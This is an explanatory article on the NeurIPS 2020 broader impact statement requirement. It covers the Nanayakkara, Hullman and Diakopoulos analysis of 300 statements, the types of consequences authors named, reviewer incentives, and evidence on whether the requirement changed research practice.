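# What NeurIPS 2020 broader impact statements said about the consequences of AI research

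## What did NeurIPS require in 2020, and how were the statements studied?

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading annual machine learning conference, required every paper to include a broader impact statement, a section on how the work might benefit or harm society. No big machine learning conference had required one from everybody before. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos (2021) of Northwestern University read 300 of the published statements and sorted what they found into themes. They presented the study, *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, at AIES, a conference on artificial intelligence, ethics and society.

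Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so acceptance at NeurIPS matters for jobs and promotions. Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), each technical reviewer (an ordinary researcher who judges scientific quality) scored around four to six papers from 1 to 10 without seeing the authors' names. An area chair led the discussion of each paper, and senior area chairs and program chairs made the final decisions. Paper Copilot's statistics page, *NeurIPS 2020 Venue Overview*, lists 9,467 submissions and 1,899 acceptances, or about one in five, so authors pay close attention to anything a reviewer might want.

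### The 2018 proposal

The idea of using that attention for ethical ends came from a 2018 blog post by members of the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery. They later reissued the post as a paper, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). They complained that computing researchers advertise the benefits of their work and leave out the harms, and compared this to a medical profession that reported the benefits of treatments and ignored the side effects.

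They wanted reviewers to insist that papers and grant proposals discuss all "reasonable" broader impacts, negative as well as positive, with citations. As a rough first test of "reasonable", they suggested that a paper should address any relevant harm the media have reported widely.

Under the proposal by Hecht and colleagues, reviewers would reject a paper that misdescribed its impacts. One of their examples is a hypothetical system that predicts illness from people's behaviour on social media. Reviewers would reject a paper on this system if it praised early diagnosis but did not mention privacy and discrimination. Conferences could still publish a paper that everyone agreed would do more harm than good. Hecht and colleagues preferred to let a record of such papers count against a researcher's career.

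To the objection that nobody can foresee all the uses of a technique, Hecht and colleagues replied that researchers already make forecasts when they promise benefits. They also argued that some harms, such as job losses from driverless vehicles, were obvious years in advance. This reply works well against an author who promises better medicine but claims to be unable to foresee misuse. It is much weaker against a theorist who proves a bound and promises no benefits, and NeurIPS eventually made an exception for such work. Hecht and colleagues also expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, which they discouraged but considered better than saying nothing.

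### The rule

The NeurIPS organisers first announced their broader impact requirement in a blog post. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) quotes the post as saying that authors "are asked to include a section" on broader impact, including possible societal consequences. The organisers said the community's growing influence obliged it to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as beneficial products.

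In NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020), the program chairs, Hsuan-Tien Lin, Maria-Florina Balcan, Raia Hadsell and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, required authors to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work". The statement had to cover ethical aspects and future societal consequences, and authors were to "discuss both positive and negative outcomes". It did not count toward the limit of eight content pages.

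Authors could also decline to discuss broader impacts, within limits. In NeurIPS's *FAQ for Authors* (2020), the chairs confirmed that the section was mandatory but said that authors whose work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application, were "free to write that a Broader Impact discussion is not applicable". The official paper template was looser and did not mention theory. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) quotes its instruction that authors who believe the section is not applicable to them "can simply state this". About one published paper in ten contained an opt-out, meaning a statement that used this permission.

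Other fields had similar requirements, but Prunkl and colleagues found no close match. University ethics boards look mainly at research on human subjects and its direct effects on those people. Funders such as the US National Science Foundation ask about wider effects, but their wording invites applicants to list benefits. NeurIPS asked everyone who submitted a paper to discuss wider effects, both good and bad. These statements were due at submission, when the research was already finished, whereas ethics boards and funders review projects that can still change.

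### Could a statement sink a paper?

The chairs said in the FAQ that a submission could not be rejected solely on the basis of its broader impact section. But in the call for papers, they reserved the right to reject a submission on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". The grounds included methods, applications or data that create or reinforce unfair bias, or that have harm as a primary purpose.

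The two rules are compatible if one is about the statement and the other about the research, and the review form did separate them. According to the reviewer guidelines, question 11 asked whether the authors had adequately addressed broader impact, and reviewers could answer "yes", "no" or "only partially". Question 12 asked whether the submission itself raised ethical concerns. Answering yes flagged the paper, and if the area chair agreed, people with expertise in ethics and machine learning would look at it. Michael Littman, who handled communications for the conference, described the same process to VentureBeat in *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020). He said reviewers and area chairs would assess only technical contributions, and a flagged paper would also need approval from the ethics reviewers.

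The purpose of question 11 was therefore unclear. Reviewers had to grade the statement, but nobody had told them what effect a bad grade should have.

Hullman, one of the three researchers behind the study, described a worse problem for candid authors in a blog post written just after the conference, *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (2020). A reviewer might see nothing troubling in a paper, then read a thoughtful statement that points out a danger and flag the paper, and the ethics reviewers might then recommend rejection. The conference would technically have kept its promise, since the research was the reason for rejection, but it was the statement that led the reviewer to flag the paper. An author who knew of a risk that reviewers would probably miss was therefore a little safer not mentioning it. Hullman raised this as a concern about incentives and had no case of it happening.

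In their own account, which Hullman quotes, the chairs reported that about 9% of submissions had no broader impact section and that they rejected none of them for it. However, they required the section in the final version of every accepted paper. The separate ethics review led to four rejections that year.

Authors could not know any of this when they submitted in June. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports a small survey in which most submitters thought reviewers had not considered their statements. Almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them. NeurIPS had kept the section from the 2018 proposal but dropped the sanction for doing it badly.

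### What authors had to go on

Ashurst and colleagues call the official guidance on what to write "lightweight", which seems fair. The call for papers had two sentences on the topic. In the FAQ, the chairs supplied sample wording with blanks, covering a positive impact, then possible negative consequences, then a caution about what might follow if the system failed. They also gave one published paper as an example. They did not list kinds of harm to consider or explain how to work out an algorithm's effects on people. At a town hall in 2019, organisers had raised the idea of requiring authors to report their models' carbon footprint, but VentureBeat found no such requirement in the 2020 call.

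For further guidance, the chairs linked to outside help, including two unofficial guides. One was a blog post by Brent Hecht, the lead author of the 2018 proposal. In a passage that Hullman quotes, Hecht gave the clearest advice anyone gave on reviewing, which was that reviewers should judge how rigorously authors disclose impacts, not the impacts themselves. He noted that the NeurIPS leadership ought to address the point directly. The other guide came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then at Oxford. In *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*, Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues offered suggestions for authors and hoped that the exercise would build the field's expertise in governing technology. Several of them later wrote the academic analyses of the requirement, so they had some stake in its success.

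Earlier evidence suggested that researchers assess the consequences of their work badly without help. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British funder asked nanoscience applicants to list any environmental, health or societal risks of their projects. Most applicants listed relatively minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews, they blamed a lack of guidance and said they had felt "out of their depth".

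### How the study worked

Nanayakkara and colleagues used thematic analysis, a method in which researchers read texts, label passages and group the labels into recurring themes. They put the 1,899 accepted papers in random order and extracted the broader impact statements. Nanayakkara, the first author, then worked through the statements using open coding, which means creating labels while reading instead of starting with a fixed list.

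The three authors describe their method on their conference poster. They pulled relevant quotations from the statements and grouped those that seemed to express the same idea. As they added new statements, they revised the groups or started new ones, and they wrote memos to work out what each theme meant. All three met periodically to discuss and change the groupings.

The researchers stopped at 300 statements, when they reached what qualitative researchers call saturation, the point where further reading turns up little that is new. The first reading was meant to find out what kinds of things authors wrote. The researchers then went through the sample again to count how often selected themes occurred.

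Because the team read the papers in random order, the first 300 represent all the accepted papers reasonably well. Reading them by subject could have produced a sample mostly about computer vision, for example. If half of the 300 statements mention something, the share among all 1,899 should be within about five percentage points of half, at 95% confidence. A topic that occurs in one paper in a hundred had roughly a 96% chance of appearing in the sample at least once, but a consequence that appeared in only two papers had a 29% chance.

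Ashurst and colleagues later took the opposite approach, collecting all 1,898 statements still online (the conference had taken one paper down) and analysing them mostly by counting words. This method covers all of those statements but captures much less of their meaning.

### How far the findings reach

Those margins account only for sampling error. They assume that the reader labelled each passage correctly, and the design is weaker on this point because only one person did the coding. When two people label the same texts separately, they can report an agreement score such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance: κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of texts on which the two agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two readers each find a theme in 10% of statements, they would agree on 82% of statements by chance, so 91% agreement gives a kappa of only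 0.5. Nanayakkara and colleagues report no agreement score.

That is common practice for open coding, since the categories keep changing during the work. The regular meetings serve some of the same purpose. Two colleagues who ask why certain quotations belong together can expose a muddled category or get the coder to split a theme that covers two ideas. But they cannot easily tell from excerpts whether the coder skipped a passage or gradually began to apply a rule differently. The discussions therefore support the list of themes more than the counts.

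Even a much simpler task left room for judgement. When Ashurst and colleagues sorted 361 very short statements by whether they opted out, they found 74 ambiguous.

The choice of themes also depended partly on who read the statements. Hullman described herself as a curious outsider who does not publish at NeurIPS. The three had already presented a paper on uncertainty in anticipating ethical consequences at a 2020 NeurIPS workshop on the impacts of AI research, and uncertainty became one of the study's themes. Other readers might reasonably have grouped the same 300 texts differently.

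The sample excludes the four-fifths of submissions that NeurIPS did not accept, and missing or careless statements may be more common among those. The published statements may also differ from the ones reviewers saw. Authors could revise them after acceptance, and some had to because the ethics reviewers required a clearer discussion of risks before publication.

The authors were also answering a prompt. The chairs had asked for positive and negative outcomes and supplied sentences in that order, so a statement with one paragraph on each may reflect the instructions more than how the author usually thinks. The study has no comparison group of authors who wrote without the prompt.

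The study examines only what researchers wrote, so it cannot show whether a predicted harm happened or whether the research caused it. An omission also doesn't prove that the writer overlooked an issue. Someone who didn't mention surveillance may have thought of it and decided not to draw a reviewer's attention to it.

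## Which consequences did authors name, and how did they describe them?

Authors mentioned efficiency more often than any other type of consequence. Nanayakkara and colleagues, who sorted the consequences into eleven types, found efficiency in 90 of the 300 statements and bias in 72. Some of the types are familiar from public debate about AI, and others are closer to the results an engineer would report.

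### The eleven types

| Type of impact | What it concerns | Statements (of 300) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Time, computing power or data needed | 90 | 30% |
| Bias | Unfair treatment of groups, or skewed data and estimates | 72 | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | Whether a system keeps working under errors, attacks or new conditions | 64 | 21% |
| Privacy | Exposure or protection of personal information | 58 | 19% |
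| Generalizability | Whether a method carries over to other tasks or settings | 46 | 15% |
| Accuracy | How often a system is right | 38 | 13% |
| Interpretability | Whether people can understand a system's output | 31 | 10% |
| Environment | Energy use and other environmental effects | 30 | 10% |
| Labor | Jobs and working conditions | 19 | 6% |
| Media | Images, video and news, including fakes | 18 | 6% |
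| Democratization | Wider access to machine learning | 17 | 6% |

One statement can count toward several types, so the shares add up to well over 100%. The counts total 483, an average of 1.6 types per statement. The order of types with similar counts means little. For example, labor, media and democratization are one statement apart, and a different random sample of 300 statements could easily have changed their order.

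Efficiency, robustness and reliability, generalizability, accuracy and interpretability, all qualities of the system itself, make up 269 of the 483 mentions (56%). That is a large share for a section that was supposed to cover ethical aspects and future societal consequences. These qualities can't be sharply separated from effects on society, since an unreliable driverless car endangers people. Still, many authors seem to have started from the things they already measure.

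The wording of the official template probably affected the ranking too. The template listed four suggested points for authors to discuss: who might benefit, who might be put at a disadvantage, what would follow if the system failed, and whether the method leveraged biases in the data. Ashurst and colleagues noticed that some authors followed these points closely. The points more or less covered bias and reliability, which rank second and third in the table, but not privacy, jobs or the environment. The 58 mentions of privacy are therefore better evidence of what authors were thinking about than the 72 mentions of bias.

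### Benefits and harms in the same count

The table counts good and bad consequences together. The 58 for privacy includes both authors who promised to protect it and authors who feared for it.

Two of the papers that Nanayakkara and colleagues quote on privacy are about making neural networks smaller. One of them, *Directional Pruning of Deep Neural Networks* (Chao, Wang and colleagues, 2020), is about removing connections that a network can do without. It describes privacy as a benefit, because a small network can run on a person's own device, so the person does not have to send data to a company's servers.

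In *FleXOR*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2020) worked on quantization, which compresses a neural network by storing each of its numbers in fewer bits. They wrote that compression could worsen privacy breaches and surveillance because it lets neural networks run on cheap devices.

These two predictions are compatible. Chao and colleagues had in mind users who want to keep their data from a cloud provider, and Lee and colleagues had in mind people under surveillance. The same smaller network could help those users and hurt the people being watched. Each team's point applies to the other team's work, which is a good reason to ask authors for both benefits and harms.

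The same caution applies to the lower rows of the table. Authors who mention the environment may be worried about how much electricity large models use, or they may be promising to reduce it, which is a natural claim for a paper on efficiency.

### Two meanings of "bias"

The count for bias is further complicated because authors used the word in both a social and a statistical sense. A system is biased in the social sense if it treats some group of people unfairly. Statistical bias is the difference between the average estimate over many samples and the true value.

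A system can be unfair without being statistically biased, or the reverse. Suppose a company trains a model on its past hiring decisions, in which managers tended to turn down qualified women. A model that predicts those decisions perfectly has no statistical bias as a predictor of what the managers would have done, but it continues to turn down qualified women. Statisticians, meanwhile, often accept a little bias on purpose by pulling extreme estimates toward the average, because the estimates then vary less from sample to sample. This need not be unfair to anyone.

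When an author writes that a method "reduces bias", a reader needs to know whether "bias" means a skewed estimate or unfairness. Correcting a skewed estimate does not by itself make a system fair, though the sentence can easily give that impression. Counting words doesn't separate the two meanings. Ashurst and colleagues, who counted words across all the papers, took "bias" and "biases" as signs of a concern with fairness.

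### How authors expressed consequences

Statements on the same subject could still read very differently. Nanayakkara and colleagues describe the differences along five dimensions: valence, orientation, specificity, uncertainty and composition.

Valence is whether the author presents a consequence as good or bad. The call for papers asked for both, but some authors wrote only about benefits. Others mentioned negative consequences only briefly or said their work had none. Ashurst and colleagues found the same positive tilt when they counted positive and negative words across all the papers. A positive statement can be honest, since some research has far more benefits than risks, but if it never mentions a harm, readers can't tell whether the author looked for one.

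A consequence's orientation is whether it concerns society or technical performance. Faster training, for example, is a technical consequence that can lead to a societal one, such as cheaper surveillance. Many authors described only the technical consequences. Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors implied a broader impact statement did not apply to them, then described in detail what their work would do for their own field.

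The statements varied in specificity, or how much detail they gave. At one extreme, Ashurst and colleagues quote authors who wrote only that their method "brings risk". At the other, a team that trained a language model to write summaries people prefer explained that a malicious developer could use the same technique to train a model to manipulate people's beliefs, by rewarding it for changing their minds instead of for summarising well. The second statement is more useful because it gives readers enough detail to dispute the claim or try to prevent the harm.

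Uncertainty is how sure the author sounds. Most forecasts about research deserve some hedging, but words like "may" and "could" give little sense of how likely an outcome is, since "could" fits both a nearly certain outcome and a barely possible one. An author can be more informative by saying what the outcome depends on, such as whether a hospital keeps a doctor in charge of the final decision.

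Some authors went through the template's four points in order. Others wrote almost entirely about benefits and added one caveat at the end. A hypothetical example would be six sentences on better medical scans, followed by a seventh noting that people can misuse any technology. That statement technically covers positive and negative outcomes, but its caveat would be just as true of almost any other paper at the conference.

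### A worked example

A 2020 paper on tuberculosis care shows how the types and dimensions combine. It presents an algorithm designed to help community health workers, who deliver basic care in places with few resources, decide which patients to call each day. A worker can reach only a small share of the patients and does not know whether the others are taking their medicine. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of whether each patient is taking it and picks the calls that should do the most good. In a simulation with 200 patients, it took 3 seconds, compared with 3,708 for an earlier method, and the results were nearly identical.

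The researchers begin their statement with a benefit, better care where resources are scarce. None of the eleven types covers health as such. They then turn to harms, starting with the effects of the algorithm's speed. Because it can plan for thousands of patients at once, far more than a person could, a health programme might be tempted to automate its calls and texts. Health workers might lose their jobs, which belongs under labor. Patients might have less human contact, and those with little access to technology might unfairly get less care, which is bias in the social sense, though the researchers never use the word "bias".

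They also say that if a worker records a missed dose for a patient who took the medicine, the algorithm may give bad advice about that patient the next day. One coder might file this under accuracy and another under robustness and reliability. They add that the algorithm is a black box that would probably replace a scheduling rule people could understand, so administrators would find it harder to check why some patients got attention and others didn't. In this case, the effect on interpretability is a harm.

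The statement has one paragraph on benefits and three mostly on risks. The researchers discuss both technical and societal consequences, tracing a path from a fast algorithm to lost jobs, and they specify who might lose and how. They cite evidence that health workers do good, but they say only that their own system has the "potential to improve" care. The people affected include patients, health workers and the administrators who have to audit the system.

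The researchers do not discuss privacy, though they tested the algorithm on daily records of whether patients took their tuberculosis medicine, which many people would consider sensitive. The count of 58 leaves out statements like this one because it includes only authors who brought up privacy. The number of papers with a privacy problem could be quite different.

### Who is affected, and when

Nanayakkara and colleagues found that 193 of the 300 statements, nearly two thirds, identified who would feel the consequences. The template had asked who might benefit and who might lose out, so it is surprising that the other 107 identified nobody. Some of these will be opt-outs, but opt-outs made up only about a tenth of all published statements, so they can't account for most of the 107.

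Only 31 authors or teams gave any timeframe. This matters because two people can reach opposite conclusions about the same algorithm if one looks six months ahead and the other looks ten years ahead. Ashurst and colleagues found one statement that considered only impacts within about the next six months. The team that worked on summaries hoped, in the short term, to improve applications that are currently optimized for crude targets such as clicks. In the long term, they expected the mistakes of more capable systems to be harder to spot and to have worse consequences.

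A prediction without a date is also hard to check. If an author wrote in 2020 that a method might put translators out of work, nobody could show in any later year that the author was wrong, because it could still happen.

### Theoretical work

Theorists disagreed about whether broader impact statements were relevant to their work. In 27 statements, they said that theoretical work like theirs had either no foreseeable consequences, no negative ones, or no ethical ones. In 30, they said that it might have indirect consequences.

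Some of the 27 make stronger claims than others. Saying that the work has no *foreseeable* consequences admits to not knowing what will happen, while saying that it has no *negative* consequences is a forecast. That forecast is bold when the reason given is that the work is too abstract to have applications, because someone who can't say what people will do with a theorem can't rule out harmful uses.

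The 30 who mentioned indirect effects had the better argument, I think most readers would agree, but not always a more useful statement.

A proof can lead to a faster algorithm, and the algorithm to a product that helps or hurts people, but this is true of nearly any proof. To be more specific, an author would have to pick a likely application and work through its consequences, as the tuberculosis researchers did with theirs.

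### What authors recommended, and to whom

Many authors also suggested what to do about the harms they predicted. The most common recommendations, in 62 statements, were about using the technology safely and effectively. Nineteen statements had recommendations on fair outcomes, 16 on privacy and 3 on the environment. A statement could contain more than one kind of recommendation.

Much of the advice on safe use is about what to do before relying on a system. "Learning to summarize with human feedback", for example, noted that its training data came from a lightly moderated website and contained offensive and biased material. It recommended thoroughly studying the potential harms before releasing the models to users. It also suggested that people from affected groups help define good model behaviour and be hired to judge the model's output.

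These numbers are lower than those in the table of types. Bias came up in 72 statements and advice on fairness in 19, while the environment came up in 30 and advice about it in 3. Some of the consequences mentioned may have been benefits, such as saving electricity, which need no remedy. Without separate counts of benefits and harms, we can't tell how many of the harms went without a suggested remedy.

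Nanayakkara and colleagues also looked at whom authors held responsible. In 72 of the 300 statements, authors named somebody who should act. In 22, they called for action without saying who should take it, as a phrase like "care must be taken" does. At least 206 statements did neither.

The tuberculosis researchers wanted users to remember that the advice is only as good as the data they enter, and system designers to weigh better performance against the ability to audit decisions. This division of responsibility is sensible, since a researcher who publishes an algorithm does not run the clinic that adopts it, but those users and designers may never read the paper. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) found in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* that researchers continued to pass responsibility to others the next year.

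### Catastrophic accidents and loss of control

None of the eleven types is about catastrophic accidents or people losing control of AI systems, but some authors may still have mentioned them. A subject may lack its own type because it came up too rarely, or because mentions of it were spread across other types. Health has no type of its own either, although Ashurst and colleagues found that "medical" was the most frequent word for an area of application in the statements.

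At least one accepted paper contained such a warning. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Such a system may do damage that its designers forgot to forbid. The researchers penalised it for actions that changed how well it could pursue a different, randomly generated goal. In their main configuration, the system earned 98% of the usual reward and caused just over half the usual side effects.

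One paper's broader impact statement told developers to consider how the algorithms it discussed might produce behaviour "with catastrophic impact", and not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty. It also warned that developers might "cut corners" on safety to stay ahead of competitors if the penalty makes a system worse at its main task.

This paper may or may not have been among the 300. If it was, the warning could have been counted under robustness and reliability, and the instructions to developers under advice on safe use. The published counts would then not show that the authors had a catastrophe in mind.

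## What did the requirement achieve, and where did it fall short?

The NeurIPS organisers never explained exactly what broader impact statements were for, which makes it hard to say whether they worked. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest three possible goals: to get researchers to reflect on how their work affects society, to change what they study next, and to make them less negligent and reckless. The requirement did best on reflection, at least in that it got researchers to write about society. There is almost no evidence on whether it changed anyone's research.

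### Reflection

Before 2020, influential machine learning papers rarely mentioned harm. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) read 100 of the most cited papers published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine learning conference. Only one paper discussed negative effects, and one other mentioned that there might be some. Only 15% connected the project to a need in society.

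Many authors discussed bias, surveillance or lost jobs in their 2020 statements, a clear change from earlier papers. The comparison is imperfect because Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited earlier papers, while Nanayakkara and colleagues took a random sample of the 2020 statements, whose authors were answering a prompt. After NeurIPS made the discussion optional in 2021, Liu and colleagues still found it in about a third of papers, so some of the change may have outlasted the requirement, although a new checklist was still prompting authors.

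The statements don't necessarily show how hard researchers thought about what they wrote. Full reflection includes examining your own values and motives, and someone can write a competent paragraph on surveillance without asking why they work on face recognition. Nanayakkara and colleagues saw little sign of whether researchers had reflected in this way.

Ashurst and colleagues also looked for signs of effort, such as length, across all 1,898 papers. The mean length of a statement was 169 words, or about seven sentences. The median was 138 words, and a few very long statements raised the mean. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. The statement covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and the team included people whose main contribution was this analysis. The 35 papers on natural language processing averaged 340 words with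 this statement included and 223 without it.

Ashurst and colleagues counted 185 opt-outs, or 10% of papers. They chose to include 45 of the 74 ambiguous cases; including none would give 7%, and including all would give 11%. The rate varied much more by subject. About 25% of theory papers and 24% of optimization papers opted out, but only 2% of applications papers and 1% of papers on social aspects of machine learning did.

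Three quarters of the theory papers had some kind of statement, even though the FAQ excused very theoretical work. Ashurst and colleagues take this as evidence of reflection, which is a bit generous because they treated any statement of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt, and a statement can easily exceed that length while discussing only technical benefits such as faster convergence.

### Counting positive and negative words

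Ashurst and colleagues examined whether authors gave harms as much attention as benefits by counting synonyms for "positive" and "negative" in the statements, leaving out negated uses. They took the synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The average statement had 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. It also had 1.3 synonyms for "strength" and 0.6 for "limitation".

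They call this a crude proxy because an author can describe a benefit without using any word on the list. Someone who writes that a method could help hospitals probably means it as good news, but the sentence scores zero. Similarly, "police could use this to track protesters" describes a harm but contains no synonym for "negative".

Word counts can also mislead because machine learning researchers use "positive" and "negative" as technical labels. A "false positive", for example, is a kind of mistake. One list may also contain more common words than the other, which would make even a balanced statement look lopsided. A gap of one word per statement is weak evidence on its own. Better evidence that authors favoured benefits comes from people who read the statements and found that some mentioned no harms.

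### What researchers said about writing them

Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, 74% of whom had submitted to NeurIPS. The great majority of these submitters spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% wrote it without help from outside their team. Almost half said it was not challenging. Despite confusion over how reviewers would assess the statements, 43% were confident that theirs met the requirement.

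Some supporters said the thinking itself was the most valuable part. Other respondents were scornful, and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Overall, 44% of the researchers said "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, and 56% said it was not.

Abuhamad and Rheault recruited respondents through email lists, Slack channels and social media, so people with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer. With only 37 submitters, each person counts for almost three percentage points. But the finding about how long the statements took to write is believable, since a 169-word statement should take about two hours.

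### Changes to later research

A researcher who realises that a project could do serious harm might drop it, or choose a different one next time. Nanayakkara and colleagues could not test for this so soon after the conference. They suggested interviewing researchers and checking whether concerns from one year's statements appeared in the next year's work.

Researchers who studied the statements noticed that they mostly described the effects of finished research, which suggests that authors wrote them late in the project. This was hard to avoid because NeurIPS announced the requirement in early 2020, when many projects for the June deadline were already well under way. Hecht had advised authors to start the statement early, while they could still adapt the project, but for many it was already too late.

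The requirement also faced a deeper problem with timing, which the technology scholar David Collingridge described in the 1980s. When a technology is new and easy to change, nobody can predict its social consequences, and by the time people can see them, changing it is slow and expensive. Conference submission is arguably a bad time both to change the work and to predict its consequences, because the experiments are done and hard to change, but nobody has built the products yet, so the consequences are still mostly guesswork.

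The best available evidence on ethical scrutiny late in the research process comes from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, where reviewers can flag papers for ethical concerns. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) traced 446 flagged papers that were withdrawn or rejected and later reappeared in public. They found no change related to the concern in 217 of them. In another 153, the research teams had mainly changed how they wrote about the concern. Only 76 teams (17%) had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing information that identified people or by adding safety tests.

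These figures may understate the effect of the flags, because Nishi and colleagues could not count projects that authors abandoned. Some flags were probably mistaken, and ignoring those was not a failure. Even so, a flag puts more pressure on authors than an impact statement does, because a reviewer has raised a specific objection. If flags rarely change a finished project, a paragraph that authors write about their own work is unlikely to do so. It could still influence their next project, an effect that Nishi and colleagues did not study.

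### Negligence and recklessness

Nanayakkara and colleagues follow the philosopher Heather Douglas in defining recklessness as "proceeding in the face of unreasonable risk" and negligence as failing to foresee and mitigate such a risk. Suppose a team releases a face recognition system that a government could use to hunt down dissidents. The team was negligent if it never considered this use, and reckless if it knew the risk was unreasonable and released the system anyway.

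The requirement should reduce negligence because it makes authors look for risks. Nanayakkara and colleagues argue that authors also reduce recklessness when they recommend safeguards, but this is less convincing because advice lowers the risk only if somebody follows it. An author who describes a grave danger and then publishes the work unchanged may have gone from negligent to reckless. Even a year later, few authors went further than advice. In a sample of 231 statements from 2021, Liu and colleagues found 26 that proposed a way to mitigate harm and only 5 whose authors had put one into practice.

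Nobody can tell from the statements alone how many risks the authors missed, because that would take an independent list of each paper's risks. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) comes closest, with a critical reading of 35 statements. It found that some authors treated benefits to companies or governments as benefits in general, while others seemed to think of harm only as war or mass disaster. The statements often overlooked minority groups. Some presented defences against attacks on AI systems as inherently good without considering their limitations. One team wrote that a failure of its method might confuse engineers but would have no negative consequences for society.

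Boyarskaya and colleagues also found some careful statements. One team pointed out that its method could hurt people who earn money labelling data online. Another looked at the risks of the remedies, such as relying too much on automated methods.

The analysis gives examples of each tendency but no counts, so it is impossible to tell which was more common. It covers only the 35 papers that authors had posted online before a workshop deadline, and some authors may have improved their statements before the conference.

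### Other benefits and risks

Prunkl and colleagues hoped that the statements would also be useful to people other than their authors. Regulators often react to a new technology long after it starts causing problems, and early warnings from researchers could shorten the delay. The statements could also show where researchers agree about risks. Ashurst and colleagues found some evidence of such agreement, since privacy, fairness, robustness and safety came up repeatedly. A policymaker could use that list to look for harms researchers tend to forget, but neither group reports anyone doing so.

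Prunkl and colleagues also thought the requirement could backfire. A statement that played down the risks might falsely reassure readers. Researchers might resent ethics or treat it as a formality, and the field might split along political lines. Ashurst and colleagues found many poor statements and think the very short ones may be a sign that authors were trivialising the subject. Resentment is harder to detect in a published paper, but the survey by Abuhamad and Rheault found some. One respondent called the requirement "one more burden" on "already overworked researchers".

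### Why so many statements were thin

Weak incentives are among the most plausible of the possible causes of poor statements that Prunkl and colleagues list. A good statement took time away from the paper and brought the author no reward, and in the survey most of the people who spent under an hour on theirs still had papers accepted. Prunkl and colleagues suggested prizes for good statements. But the conference's incentives can't be the only factor, because the GPT-3 team worked under the same rules and wrote a 4,337-word statement.

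The limited guidance also affected the statements, and authors seem to have used what little they had. The chairs' example was 191 words long, close to the average statement. Where the instructions were unclear, authors interpreted them differently. Ashurst and colleagues found that some considered only new kinds of harm and others wrote about whether people could reproduce their results. They suspect that some authors confused the section with the impact statement in a grant application, which is meant to advertise benefits. In the survey, 92% said that examples would have helped, though very detailed instructions tend to produce boilerplate.

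Authors wrote their statements at the end of their projects because they got late notice of the requirement. But that doesn't explain why they wrote so little, since they still had a few months for a two-hour task.

Conflicts of interest are harder to test. About 39% of the papers had at least one author from industry, and such authors may prefer to discuss minor risks, or risks that don't threaten their employer. If companies had discouraged their researchers from writing statements, those researchers should have opted out more often than academics. Ashurst and colleagues found an opt-out rate of 7% for papers written entirely in industry, 9% for mixed teams and 11% for purely academic papers. There were only eight opt-outs among industry papers, so the differences mean little. Opt-out rates also wouldn't show whether a company had approved a long statement that left out the one risk it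 cared about. Academics have conflicts of interest too, since criticising their own method could make it harder to publish.

It is also difficult to foresee what people will do with a general method. Boyarskaya and colleagues give the example of programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Developers first built them for product reviews, and others later used them to predict suicidal intent. The high opt-out rate among theory papers fits this explanation, although theorists also had explicit permission to opt out.

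Surprisingly, almost half of the submitters in the survey found the statement easy to write. Perhaps they only named possible misuses, which can take just a minute or two. Working out how likely a misuse is, and whether the paper makes it more likely, could be a research project in itself.

### Can computer scientists do this at all?

Some critics think that authors were the wrong people to write the statements. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a 2018 blog post in which Eytan Adar worried that the results would be closer to "speculative fiction" than to useful ethics. Some survey respondents said they did not feel qualified. Prunkl and colleagues compare the requirement to asking ethicists for a statement on whether a computer can feasibly implement some concept of fairness, which would seem inappropriate.

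Researchers know things that an ethicist would struggle to find out, such as when their method fails. The tuberculosis team could warn about mistaken entries because it understood how the algorithm used each day's records. But many authors lacked knowledge of the people their work could affect.

Boyarskaya and colleagues want researchers to consult the people a system may affect, and to work with experts such as social workers from the design stage onward. There is a little evidence that outside expertise helps. In the British experiment, the nanoscience applicants who dealt more fully with larger impacts had involved specialists from other disciplines, though they may also have cared more about the issue to begin with.

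Consultation suits some papers better than others. A team that builds a tool for clinics can talk to patients and nurses, but a theorist who proves a bound has no obvious group to ask. Consulting people for every submission would also be very expensive.

Ashurst and colleagues argue that one year was too short a trial, especially with so little guidance and warning. In a second year, authors would have known about the requirement when they started their projects and would have had almost 1,900 examples to learn from. The short trial is a good reason not to call the requirement a failure, but it doesn't show that the statements would have improved. One survey respondent expected authors to copy old statements until the exercise became "pro forma".

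Experience with grant applications is not very encouraging. Researchers were already complaining in 2007 about the quality of the impact statements that the US National Science Foundation required. The UK's research funder later dropped its separate impact section because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself. NeurIPS authors asked for more guidance and flexibility, and the conference dropped its section after one year, so nobody found out whether the statements would have improved with practice or only become more alike.

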